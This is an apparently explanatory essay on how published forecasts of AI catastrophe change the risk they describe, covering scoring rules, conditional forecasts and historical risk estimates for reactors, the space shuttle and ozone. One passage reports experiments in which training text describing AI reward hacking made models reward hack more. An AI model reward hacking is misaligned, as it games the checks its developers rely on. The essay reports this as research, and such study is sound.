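According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. He defined it as a false belief that leads to new behavior, which then makes the belief come true, in a passage quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. For example, a rumor that a sound bank is about to fail can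 cause it to fail.

Two papers in 1954 partly answered Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, showed that a public forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect and still come true. In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning under the name "performative prediction". For example, when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there and the road fills up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step process in which developers fit a model to data and people's use of the model then changes the data.

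### Sleepwalk bias

The researcher Stefan Schubert thinks that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. He calls this "sleepwalk bias", because such predictions assume that people will sleepwalk into a danger they can see. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because people don't clearly separate predictions from warnings. A figure that was reasonable as a warning then looks too pessimistic as a prediction.

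If people who forecast AI catastrophes share this bias, their figures are too high. Schubert presents it as one consideration among several. Some disasters have happened despite warnings, and nobody has collected a representative sample of warnings to show how often this happens. The bias should matter less when people can't see a danger in time, or can't do much about it once they see it, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence.

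Schubert also suggests that people may predict a disaster, rather than warn of one, because the prediction may do more to prevent it. Everyone knows that somebody will do something about a serious danger, so "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" is much less alarming than "there will probably be a disaster, whatever people do about it."

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* says that climate scientists face the same temptation and are more conservative in their papers than in the popular media. Publicly allowing for the climate policies they expect might weaken the alarm that leads governments to adopt them. Reassurance can also be self-defeating, since people who hear that a danger is small may stop guarding against it.

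### When an accurate forecast exists

A published forecast is accurate if it still equals the risk after people have reacted to it. Suppose that publishing a probability q makes the risk of a catastrophe

r = 0.30 − 0.5q

In a simple hypothetical case, a forecast of 0% leaves the risk at 30%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point, until the risk reaches zero at a forecast of 60%. A forecast of 30% is then wrong, because it lowers the risk to 15%. A forecast of 20% is accurate, because 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. A forecaster could find it before publishing by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the risk it would produce. Starting from 30%, this gives 15%, then 22.5%, then 18.75%, and the figures approach 20%.

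Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that an accurate forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The reason is visible on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and risk are equal.

If a government acts only when a published forecast reaches a fixed threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose it acts only if the forecast is 10% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 30% to 2%. Any forecast of 10% or more is then too high, because the government acts and the risk falls to 2%, while any forecast below 10% is too low, because the risk stays at 30%.

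One reader of the essay on self-defeating predictions replied that sudden jumps like this are unusual. Suppose instead that nobody knows the government's exact threshold, and that the chance of the government acting rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 9% to certainty at 11%. The accurate forecast is then 10.4%, because it produces a 70% chance of action and so an average risk of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 30% = 10.4%.

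An accurate forecast usually exists, but it may not be very informative. If the risk without action doubled from 30% to 60%, the accurate forecast would hardly change, to 10.7%, because it mainly reflects the point at which the government acts. An official who saw only these forecasts could easily conclude that the two dangers were equally serious.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can be right on average even when the response jumps, if they vary their forecasts at random. With the fixed 10% threshold, a forecaster could say "just under 10%" on two occasions out of seven and "10%" on the other five. The risk would be 30% after the lower figure and 2% after the higher one, which averages 10%. But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be very well calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Here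 the forecaster says roughly 10% every time, although the risk is always either 30% or 2%. The method also needs many occasions, so it doesn't work for human extinction, which can happen only once.

### Why the best score can come from a wrong figure

Scoring rules can make matters worse. In the case where the risk is 0.30 − 0.5q, the accurate forecast is 20%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who publishes q expects a score of

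(q − r)² + r(1 − r) = 2q² − 1.1q + 0.30

This is lowest at q = 27.5%. The table shows why.

| Forecast q | Resulting risk r | Cost of inaccuracy, (q − r)² | Cost of unpredictability, r(1 − r) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.149 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.150 |

When a forecast can't affect the event, the penalty for unpredictability is the same whatever the forecaster says, so honesty gives the best score. Here, raising the forecast to 27.5% makes the catastrophe rarer and therefore easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the penalty for a forecast that is 11.25 percentage points too high. The log score has a similar flaw and favors a forecast of about 26.6%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well, learning and steering, and someone who says 27.5% to get a better score is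 steering.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast can score better than the only accurate one. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is 0% or 100%.

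Oesterheld and colleagues also found that, for a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the error is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the steepness of the response. In the example, the distance is 22.5 points and the steepness is 0.5, so the error reaches its limit of 11.25 points. Their simulations for yes-or-no questions covered only forecasts that make the event more likely, so the results are not direct evidence about self-defeating warnings. In simulations with five possible outcomes, they often found errors of more than 5–10%.

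Other scoring rules can make the error on yes-or-no questions arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But they penalize the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

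If publishing a forecast makes the catastrophe more likely, the Brier score rewards understating the risk. Suppose the risk is 0.10 + 0.5q, perhaps because alarming figures make companies race. The accurate forecast is again 20%, but the expected Brier score is now 0.10 + 0.3q, so the best forecast is 0%, which leaves the actual risk at 10%. In both examples, the forecaster gets a better expected score by lowering the risk. But when a catastrophe is already more likely than not, a forecaster can improve the expected score by making it even more likely.

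These distortions are large only when the forecaster is very influential. If each extra point in the forecast reduced the risk by 0.01 points instead of 0.5, the accurate forecast would be 29.7% and the best-scoring one 29.9%. So this problem barely affects most individual p(doom) figures. It would matter more for an official forecast that governments had promised to act on.

### A separate forecast for each response

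Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by giving a separate probability for each way that others might respond. They would tell the government with the 10% threshold that the risk is 30% if it does nothing and 2% if it acts. The government will presumably act, and both figures will still be right. The essay on self-defeating predictions recommends this approach, partly because it would expose the assumptions about regulation hidden in many p(doom) figures.

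*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) works out when a conditional forecast stays accurate after people react to it. The conditions must cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose companies read "30% if the government does nothing" and become more careful on their own. The risk without government action might fall to 20%, and the forecast would be wrong. The forecaster would also have to specify what companies do.

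Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, published a forecast in an open letter to his family on Thanksgiving, 26 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, reports that he saw about an even chance of AI destroying or disempowering humanity by the end of 2030, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development". Unlike Hubinger's sentence, this forecast has a condition as well as an event and a deadline. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle omitted the condition from its headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

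The omission changes the forecast a lot. If Jurkovic thought a slowdown would cut the risk to 10%, and gave one an 80% chance of happening, his overall probability would be only 18%. Faisal reports no figure for the risk with a slowdown, which a government would need to judge how much a slowdown could help. If a slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to check the 50% estimate, and people may well argue about whether the slowdown was "substantial".

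In the same letter, Jurkovic gave a 5–20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI has taken over or badly disrupted everyday life. Faisal applies the same "without a deliberate slowdown" condition to this figure in the article's opening summary, but gives it without a condition in the main text. Readers therefore can't tell whether it is a second warning about what could happen without a slowdown or an ordinary prediction. They need to know this before comparing it with the 50% to see how quickly Jurkovic expects the danger to grow.

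Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to mislead, because people can check only the forecast for the option they choose. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster falsely announces a terrible jam there, so everyone takes Route B, where the forecaster predicts the traffic correctly. The forecaster is never penalized for the false forecast because no one takes Route A.

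A forecaster could use the same trick with AI. Suppose they believe the risk is 12% without a pause in AI development and 8% with one, and the government will pause only if it expects that to cut the risk by at least ten percentage points. If the forecaster reports these numbers honestly, there is no pause and their expected Brier score is 0.106. If they instead report 30% without a pause and 8% with one, the government pauses, their expected score improves to 0.074, and the 30% forecast is never tested.

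*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes an earlier remedy of choosing partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen and a false forecast might be exposed. A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to pause AI. The paper proposes using several competing forecasters instead. Boeken and colleagues discuss rewarding forecasters based on how well the decision turns out for the person who makes it. Forecasters already have a stake in avoiding extinction, but they may disagree with the government about the downsides of a pause.

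### When the response depends on the danger

A pair of conditional forecasts can be honest and accurate and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the danger from AI is evident in 25 of 100 equally likely futures, and the risk of catastrophe in those futures is 40% without a pause. In the other 75, the danger is not evident and the risk without a pause is 4%. A pause halves the risk in both cases. Governments pause in 20 of the 25 futures where the danger is evident, but in only 4 of the other 75.

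| Situation | Futures with a pause | Risk with a pause | Futures without a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger evident | 20 | 20% | 5 | 40% |
| Danger not evident | 4 | 2% | 71 | 4% |
| Both together | 24 | 17% | 76 | 6% |

The bottom row averages each column according to how often each situation occurs. The average risk is (20 × 20% + 4 × 2%) / 24 = 17% for futures with a pause and (5 × 40% + 71 × 4%) / 76 = 6% for futures without one. A forecaster who gives these two figures is right about how often catastrophe occurs with and without a pause. But a government that treated the difference as the effect of a pause would reject a measure that halves the risk in each situation.

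Statisticians call this problem confounding. Evident danger makes both a pause and a catastrophe more likely, so the two tend to occur together even though a pause reduces the risk. Boeken and colleagues' proposed remedy works only if there is no such common cause. The experts' forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress in the previous section may have the same flaw.

The government should ask what the risk would be if it paused in all one hundred futures, or in none of them. The risk is 25% × 20% + 75% × 2% = 6.5% if it pauses in all of them, and 25% × 40% + 75% × 4% = 13% if it pauses in none. It could ask, "What would the risk be if governments paused in January, whatever the evidence showed by then?" It could also ask for the four separate risks in the upper rows of the table, so that officials can use the row that matches what they see.

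Jurkovic probably meant his warning in this causal sense, since he was urging governments to slow AI development. But the warning is hard to grade. If governments slow down only when AI looks dangerous, AI will have looked safe in most of the futures where nobody slows down. Humanity might survive most of those futures even if Jurkovic were right about what happens when governments ignore the danger.

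### Forecasts that may make a disaster more likely

Alarming forecasts could also bring about the disaster they predict. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, this can happen only if people or machines treat the prediction as credible and use it, and that use affects the outcome. The article's main example is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. They told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to improve remarkably, although they had picked the names at random. Eight months later, those children had gained significantly more in IQ than their classmates.

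When a forecast affects the outcome it describes, several different forecasts can be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of the probability of a bank run. The higher the forecast, the more money readers withdraw. With the formula the researchers choose for readers' behavior, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one the newspaper should print. A run is nine times as likely after the 90% forecast as after the 10% forecast, yet both have the same expected Brier score, 0.09.

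For AI, the usual worry is that forecasts of catastrophe will encourage a race. A forecast that AI will soon be able to kill everyone implies that it will be extremely powerful, and people who believe the forecast may want to build such AI before a rival does. OpenAI's history offers some evidence. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up work on human-level AI, by interesting many people in it, helping the AI company DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

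Altman's account is good evidence that years of warnings helped to create a competitor. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing a probability, because he was describing the influence of arguments and personal contacts. Nobody knows how quickly AI would have advanced without those warnings, and some of them also persuaded people to work on safety.

Forecasts could also influence AI systems directly, because developers train language models on internet text, which includes a great deal about AI turning against people. Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger, tested a version of this idea in January 2025. They trained a model on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training grades a model's answers. The model became more likely to reward hack, even though the documents only described the behavior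 and did not demonstrate it. Further training of the usual kind removed the most serious behavior.

In January 2026 Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues reported a more direct test, in which they trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose bad actions more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

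These experiments are fairly convincing evidence that descriptions of AI in training text can influence a model's behavior, but they give little reason to withhold a p(doom). The documents described how AI systems act, often at length, whereas "more than 10%" contains no such description. Novels and detailed scenarios of AI takeover are more likely to have an effect, and developers can respond by filtering out such text or adding more text in which AI behaves well.

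A self-fulfilling forecast also makes its author hard to criticize. People usually examine a prediction when it fails, and *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that one that causes its own success tends to escape scrutiny. If warnings sped up a race that led to an AI disaster, and people survived it, those who gave the warnings would look like the best forecasters.

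### Whether to overstate a risk in order to prevent it

If a higher figure would make people safer, a forecaster may wonder whether to exaggerate. Someone who judges actions by their results has a strong argument for doing so. When the risk is 0.30 − 0.5q, saying 60% instead of 20% would eliminate it. The argument is even stronger for the government with the 10% threshold. Any single figure would be wrong in that case, so a forecaster who must give one can't avoid misleading people. Saying 10% is clearly better than saying 9%, because it would cut the risk to 2% instead of leaving it at 30%.

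The argument works only if the forecaster has to give a single number. A forecaster who can give two can say that the risk is 30% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts, which is true and should persuade the government just as well. In the gradual example, the risk if nobody reacts is also 30%, so an honest warning can be more alarming than the modestly exaggerated 27.5% that a forecaster might give to improve a Brier score. Schubert's worry remains, since listeners may assume that somebody else will act, but the forecaster can reduce that danger by saying who has to act and what they have to do.

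Exaggeration works only while readers don't expect it. If readers learn that forecasters add 7.5 points to their real estimates, they will subtract 7.5 points, and the forecasters will have to add more to get the same effect. Readers can't tell which forecasters are honest, so they will discount the honest ones too.

Exaggerating a forecast can increase risk overall if governments find out and stop trusting later warnings. Suppose an inflated figure raises the chance that a government acts from 50% to 70%, and action reduces the risk by 28 points, as in the threshold example. The exaggeration then lowers expected risk by 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points. But suppose there is also a 40% chance that someone exposes it, and that exposure cuts the government's chance of acting on an equally serious warning from 50% to 10%. This raises expected risk by 0.4 × 0.4 × 28, or about 4.5 points, for each later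 warning. With these invented figures, exaggeration reduces expected risk overall if one more warning follows but increases it if two do.

Exaggeration is easiest to defend when no later warning will matter. People who expect AI to kill everyone within a few years may believe this is true of their warnings. Their listeners know this, so they have more reason than usual to suspect exaggeration.

Anyone who exaggerates a risk also needs to know how people will react. The same inflated figure might lead to a treaty, or it might persuade a rival government to build superintelligence first. It could also lead officials to choose an expensive measure over a better one. And it takes away citizens' choice about what to sacrifice for safety. A forecaster who isn't sure whether the risk is 2% or 20% is unlikely to know the effect of saying 40% well enough to justify the deception.

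Leading with the most alarming true figure is easier to justify. A forecaster may reasonably start with the risk if nobody acts, as long as the same sentence states that condition, because people need to know that risk before deciding whether to act. Jurkovic did this, and one headline still dropped the condition. Giving both figures together, "50% if nobody slows down, 10% if they do", would make the condition harder to leave out.

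## How earlier forecasts of technological disaster fared

In arguments about AI, skeptics cite the year 2000 bug, while people who are worried cite the physicists who dismissed atomic energy a few years before the first reactor. Nuclear reactors and the space shuttle are more useful for judging p(doom) figures, because experts estimated the probability of accidents and the machines then ran for decades.

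### The reactor estimate of 1975

Reactors had almost no operating record in the 1950s, so the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely a catastrophic accident was. In 1957 it put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that the commission also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes how General Electric arrived at the same number in 1966. Its engineers assumed that each of three safety subsystems would fail once in a hundred years and multiplied 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is correct only if nothing can disable all three at once.

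The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was far more thorough. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. They worked in three steps:

1. They started from an initial fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an "event tree" of what would follow if each safety system worked or failed.
2. For each safety system they drew a "fault tree" of the ways it could fail, down to pumps, valves and operators' mistakes, for which they had data.
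3. They calculated the probability of every path that ended in a melted core and added up the results.

The total was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year across the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. It also thought it was unlikely to have missed an accident important enough to change the overall risk.

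Critics attacked these calculations, and the commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that the error bands were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which raised the estimate, but had also dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems, which lowered it. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded.

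The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted the review and announced that it no longer considered the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. In a later history, the commission blamed the executive summary in particular for presenting very low probabilities with a confidence that hid how uncertain they were. Andrew Lohn's advice to ask how strong the evidence is, as well as how likely the disaster is, would have helped.

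Six months after the review, in March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not giving these risks enough priority. The study's ranking of causes was therefore its most useful product, because regulators could have acted on it even if the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was badly wrong.

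### What the count of meltdowns can settle

US reactors have had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, according to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of at least one such accident in that many reactor-years was about 17%, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence against it. Using only the US record, Siu and colleagues calculate that the true rate probably lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, so even after four decades of operation the top of the range was 80 times the bottom.

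The worldwide record is longer, but the rate depends on which accidents people count.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage worldwide to 2012, each reactor separately (Raju) | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident (Raju) | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Large releases of radioactivity to 2012, each reactor separately (Raju) | 5 | 15,247 | 1 in 3,049 |
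| Core damage in the US (Siu and colleagues) | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |
| "Major" accidents worldwide, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 2 | over 20,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Rasmussen's forecast of core melts | | | 1 in 20,000 |

The count of two comes from *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. It leaves out Three Mile Island but still gives a higher rate than the forecast. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of eight or more in 15,247 reactor-years would be about one in 700,000. But Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled designs. Of the eight accidents, two happened in French gas-cooled reactors and one at Chernobyl, which had a very different Soviet design. A single tsunami caused three more. The forecast was probably too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of two to ten,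 but may have been about right for American ones.

Some defenders of the study thought it overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high, though it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, argued more cautiously that the central estimate could not be too low by more than a factor of four. The American record is compatible with that limit but fits badly with a figure 12 times lower than Rasmussen's, which would have implied only a 2% chance of even one American meltdown by now.

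The same dispute continues over newer designs. Raju reports that Areva put the core-damage risk of its reactor at about 1 in 1.4 million per year and Westinghouse at about 1 in 2 million, and argues that the accident record rules out such figures. Siu and colleagues object to pooling data from reactors of different designs, places and decades, especially since operators changed their plants after each accident. Raju replies that his conclusion holds even if safety improved exponentially or differed greatly between regions.

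Past reactor accidents are a reason to distrust calculations of how often a new design will fail, though they can't show the true rate. They have repeatedly involved causes that the calculations treated as independent. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing 12 would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 in one day. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula allows for this kind of model error. General Electric had made the same mistake in 1966.

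Rasmussen's team had failure data for individual reactor parts, and its estimate was later tested against the record of hundreds of broadly similar reactors. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither kind of evidence, yet those who give a p(doom) to within a few percentage points claim more precision than the reactor engineers, who achieved a factor of five.

### Two estimates for the space shuttle

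In January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

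The managers had little basis for their estimate. In a 1985 safety document, NASA argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed for the design errors that engineers usually fix after a rocket's first few flights, which brought the figure to about 1 in 50. Very careful inspection might bring it below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was not achievable. NASA managers objected that those rockets had carried no crew. It was fair to ask whether uncrewed rockets were the right comparison, but the managers had no evidence that carrying a crew made a rocket a thousand times safer.

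NASA officials also took each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. The failure of a rubber seal in a booster destroyed *Challenger*. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal of this kind by a third of its radius, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood what was happening.

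NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million. But the engineers' estimates look better than they should, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after *Challenger* had exploded. Their estimates also varied widely. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the risk at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

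The 110 flights after *Challenger* are a fairer test, although NASA had redesigned the boosters by then. NASA lost one shuttle in those flights, an outcome about 330 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers' Brier score is barely better than the managers' (0.0090 against 0.0091), but their log score is clearly better (−0.05 against −0.10).

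*Columbia* broke up because insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Feynman noted that nobody had examined the external tank as closely as the boosters and engines. The estimate of 1 in 100 was about right, even though the people who gave it had not identified what would cause the next loss. An important advantage of counting past failures is that the count includes accidents from causes nobody had thought of, which a fault tree leaves out.

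### Two disasters that people worked to prevent

When people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't come, the forecast may have been wrong, or the action may have prevented the disaster. The year 2000 bug and the ozone layer are the standard examples, but it is clear only for the ozone layer that the action made the difference.

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing them. The economist Edward Yardeni gave a 70% chance that the problem would cause a severe worldwide recession. There was no recession, and very little broke, but some failures were serious. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome.

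Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less for Y2K and fared about as well. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin used such evidence to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the spending answer that those countries depended less on computers and received corrected software from suppliers elsewhere.

The defenders' first point can matter a great deal. Suppose one country has a million vulnerable systems, 10% of which will fail unless repaired, and repairs cut this to 1%. Another country has 100,000 such systems and repairs none. Each country has 10,000 failures, although repairs prevented 90,000 in the first.

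Comparing similar organizations within one country avoids part of this problem. Many small businesses and schools in rich countries did nothing and had little trouble, which is fairly good evidence that for ordinary systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke. We can't tell from this comparison what would have happened to banks, power grids and telephone networks without repairs, because almost all of their owners had made them.

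In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In successive reports, the US National Academy of Sciences changed its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

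A year after the most reassuring of these estimates, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The models had not predicted this loss because they left out reactions that take place on cloud particles in extreme cold. Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism, but official estimates of ozone loss had been falling while evidence of a much larger loss accumulated. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later tightened it to phase out CFCs almost completely.

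In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues modeled a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. In their model, two thirds of the ozone present in 1980 was gone by 2065, and the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer.

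Scientists can check much of the model because the chemistry is the same in the real world and the imagined one. They can run it with the CFCs that companies actually released and compare the results with measurements of chlorine and ozone. The 3% growth rate is less certain because it is a guess about what companies and customers would have done, and people had already begun to give up CFC spray cans in the 1970s.

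No reliable model exists of what the year 2000 bug would have done without repairs, because every program was different and no general law connects an unrepaired date to a bank failure. The best test would have been to leave a random sample of important systems unrepaired, which nobody would have allowed. A government that restricts AI and then sees no catastrophe will face the same dispute over whether its precautions were needed, unless researchers can show on a small scale what AI systems do without the safeguards.

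### Physicists who dismissed atomic energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence. Physicists at his laboratory had split nuclei by firing protons at them. A hit released far more energy than the proton carried, but almost all the protons missed, so the process consumed more energy than it produced. The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon realised that a reaction could sustain itself if a nucleus released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it.

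By 1940 physicists had found that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, and some people feared that experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. J. Harrington's article *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* reassured readers of *Scientific American*. French researchers had started a chain reaction in a mass of uranium under water, and it had died out. They warned that this result might apply only to their own experiment, but according to the article most scientists thought it very likely applied in general. Physicists in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities in August 1945.

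Anders Sandberg's essay *Don't Worry*, which borrows the article's title, explains why the reassurance failed. The neutrons in the French experiment moved too fast to split many more atoms. Engineers could build a reactor by slowing the neutrons with a suitable material, or a bomb by using a form of uranium or plutonium that fast neutrons also split. Evidence that something can't happen under present conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, or if the result clearly holds under other conditions too. Sandberg sees the same weakness in the argument that AI is safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself.

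This is a good objection to inferring permanent safety from today's failures, but it doesn't show that the feared thing is possible, and confident dismissals are sometimes right. During the Second World War, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller and two colleagues set out the case against this in a 1946 report, and no nuclear test has done so. They relied on calculations of how fast a burning atmosphere would lose energy, which apply to any bomb engineers might build, whereas Rutherford based his dismissal on the poor performance of one technique.

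### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

A common argument against alarming forecasts is that people will stop listening if the disaster doesn't come. The best evidence concerns American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that otherwise similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The study measured casualties rather than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

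Survey evidence is more mixed. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions were unrelated to the actual rate of false alarms in their county. That rate also didn't predict whether they said they took shelter. People may misreport what they do in a tornado, so the survey doesn't cancel the evidence from casualties, but it makes the size of the cry-wolf effect doubtful.

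Stating a probability seems to help people use a forecast. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people play officials who decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a large penalty. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt was a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

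The likely reason is that a probability prepares people for the times when nothing happens. A mild night is the expected result after a forecast of a 30% chance of freezing, but it makes a plain instruction to salt the roads look like a mistake. This supports stating a p(doom) rather than only giving a warning. However, the players saw many forecasts and learned the outcome of each one immediately. Someone who hears "more than 10% within the next decade" will wait ten years for one result, and may well remember only that an expert predicted the end of the world.

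### Why famous cases are a poor sample

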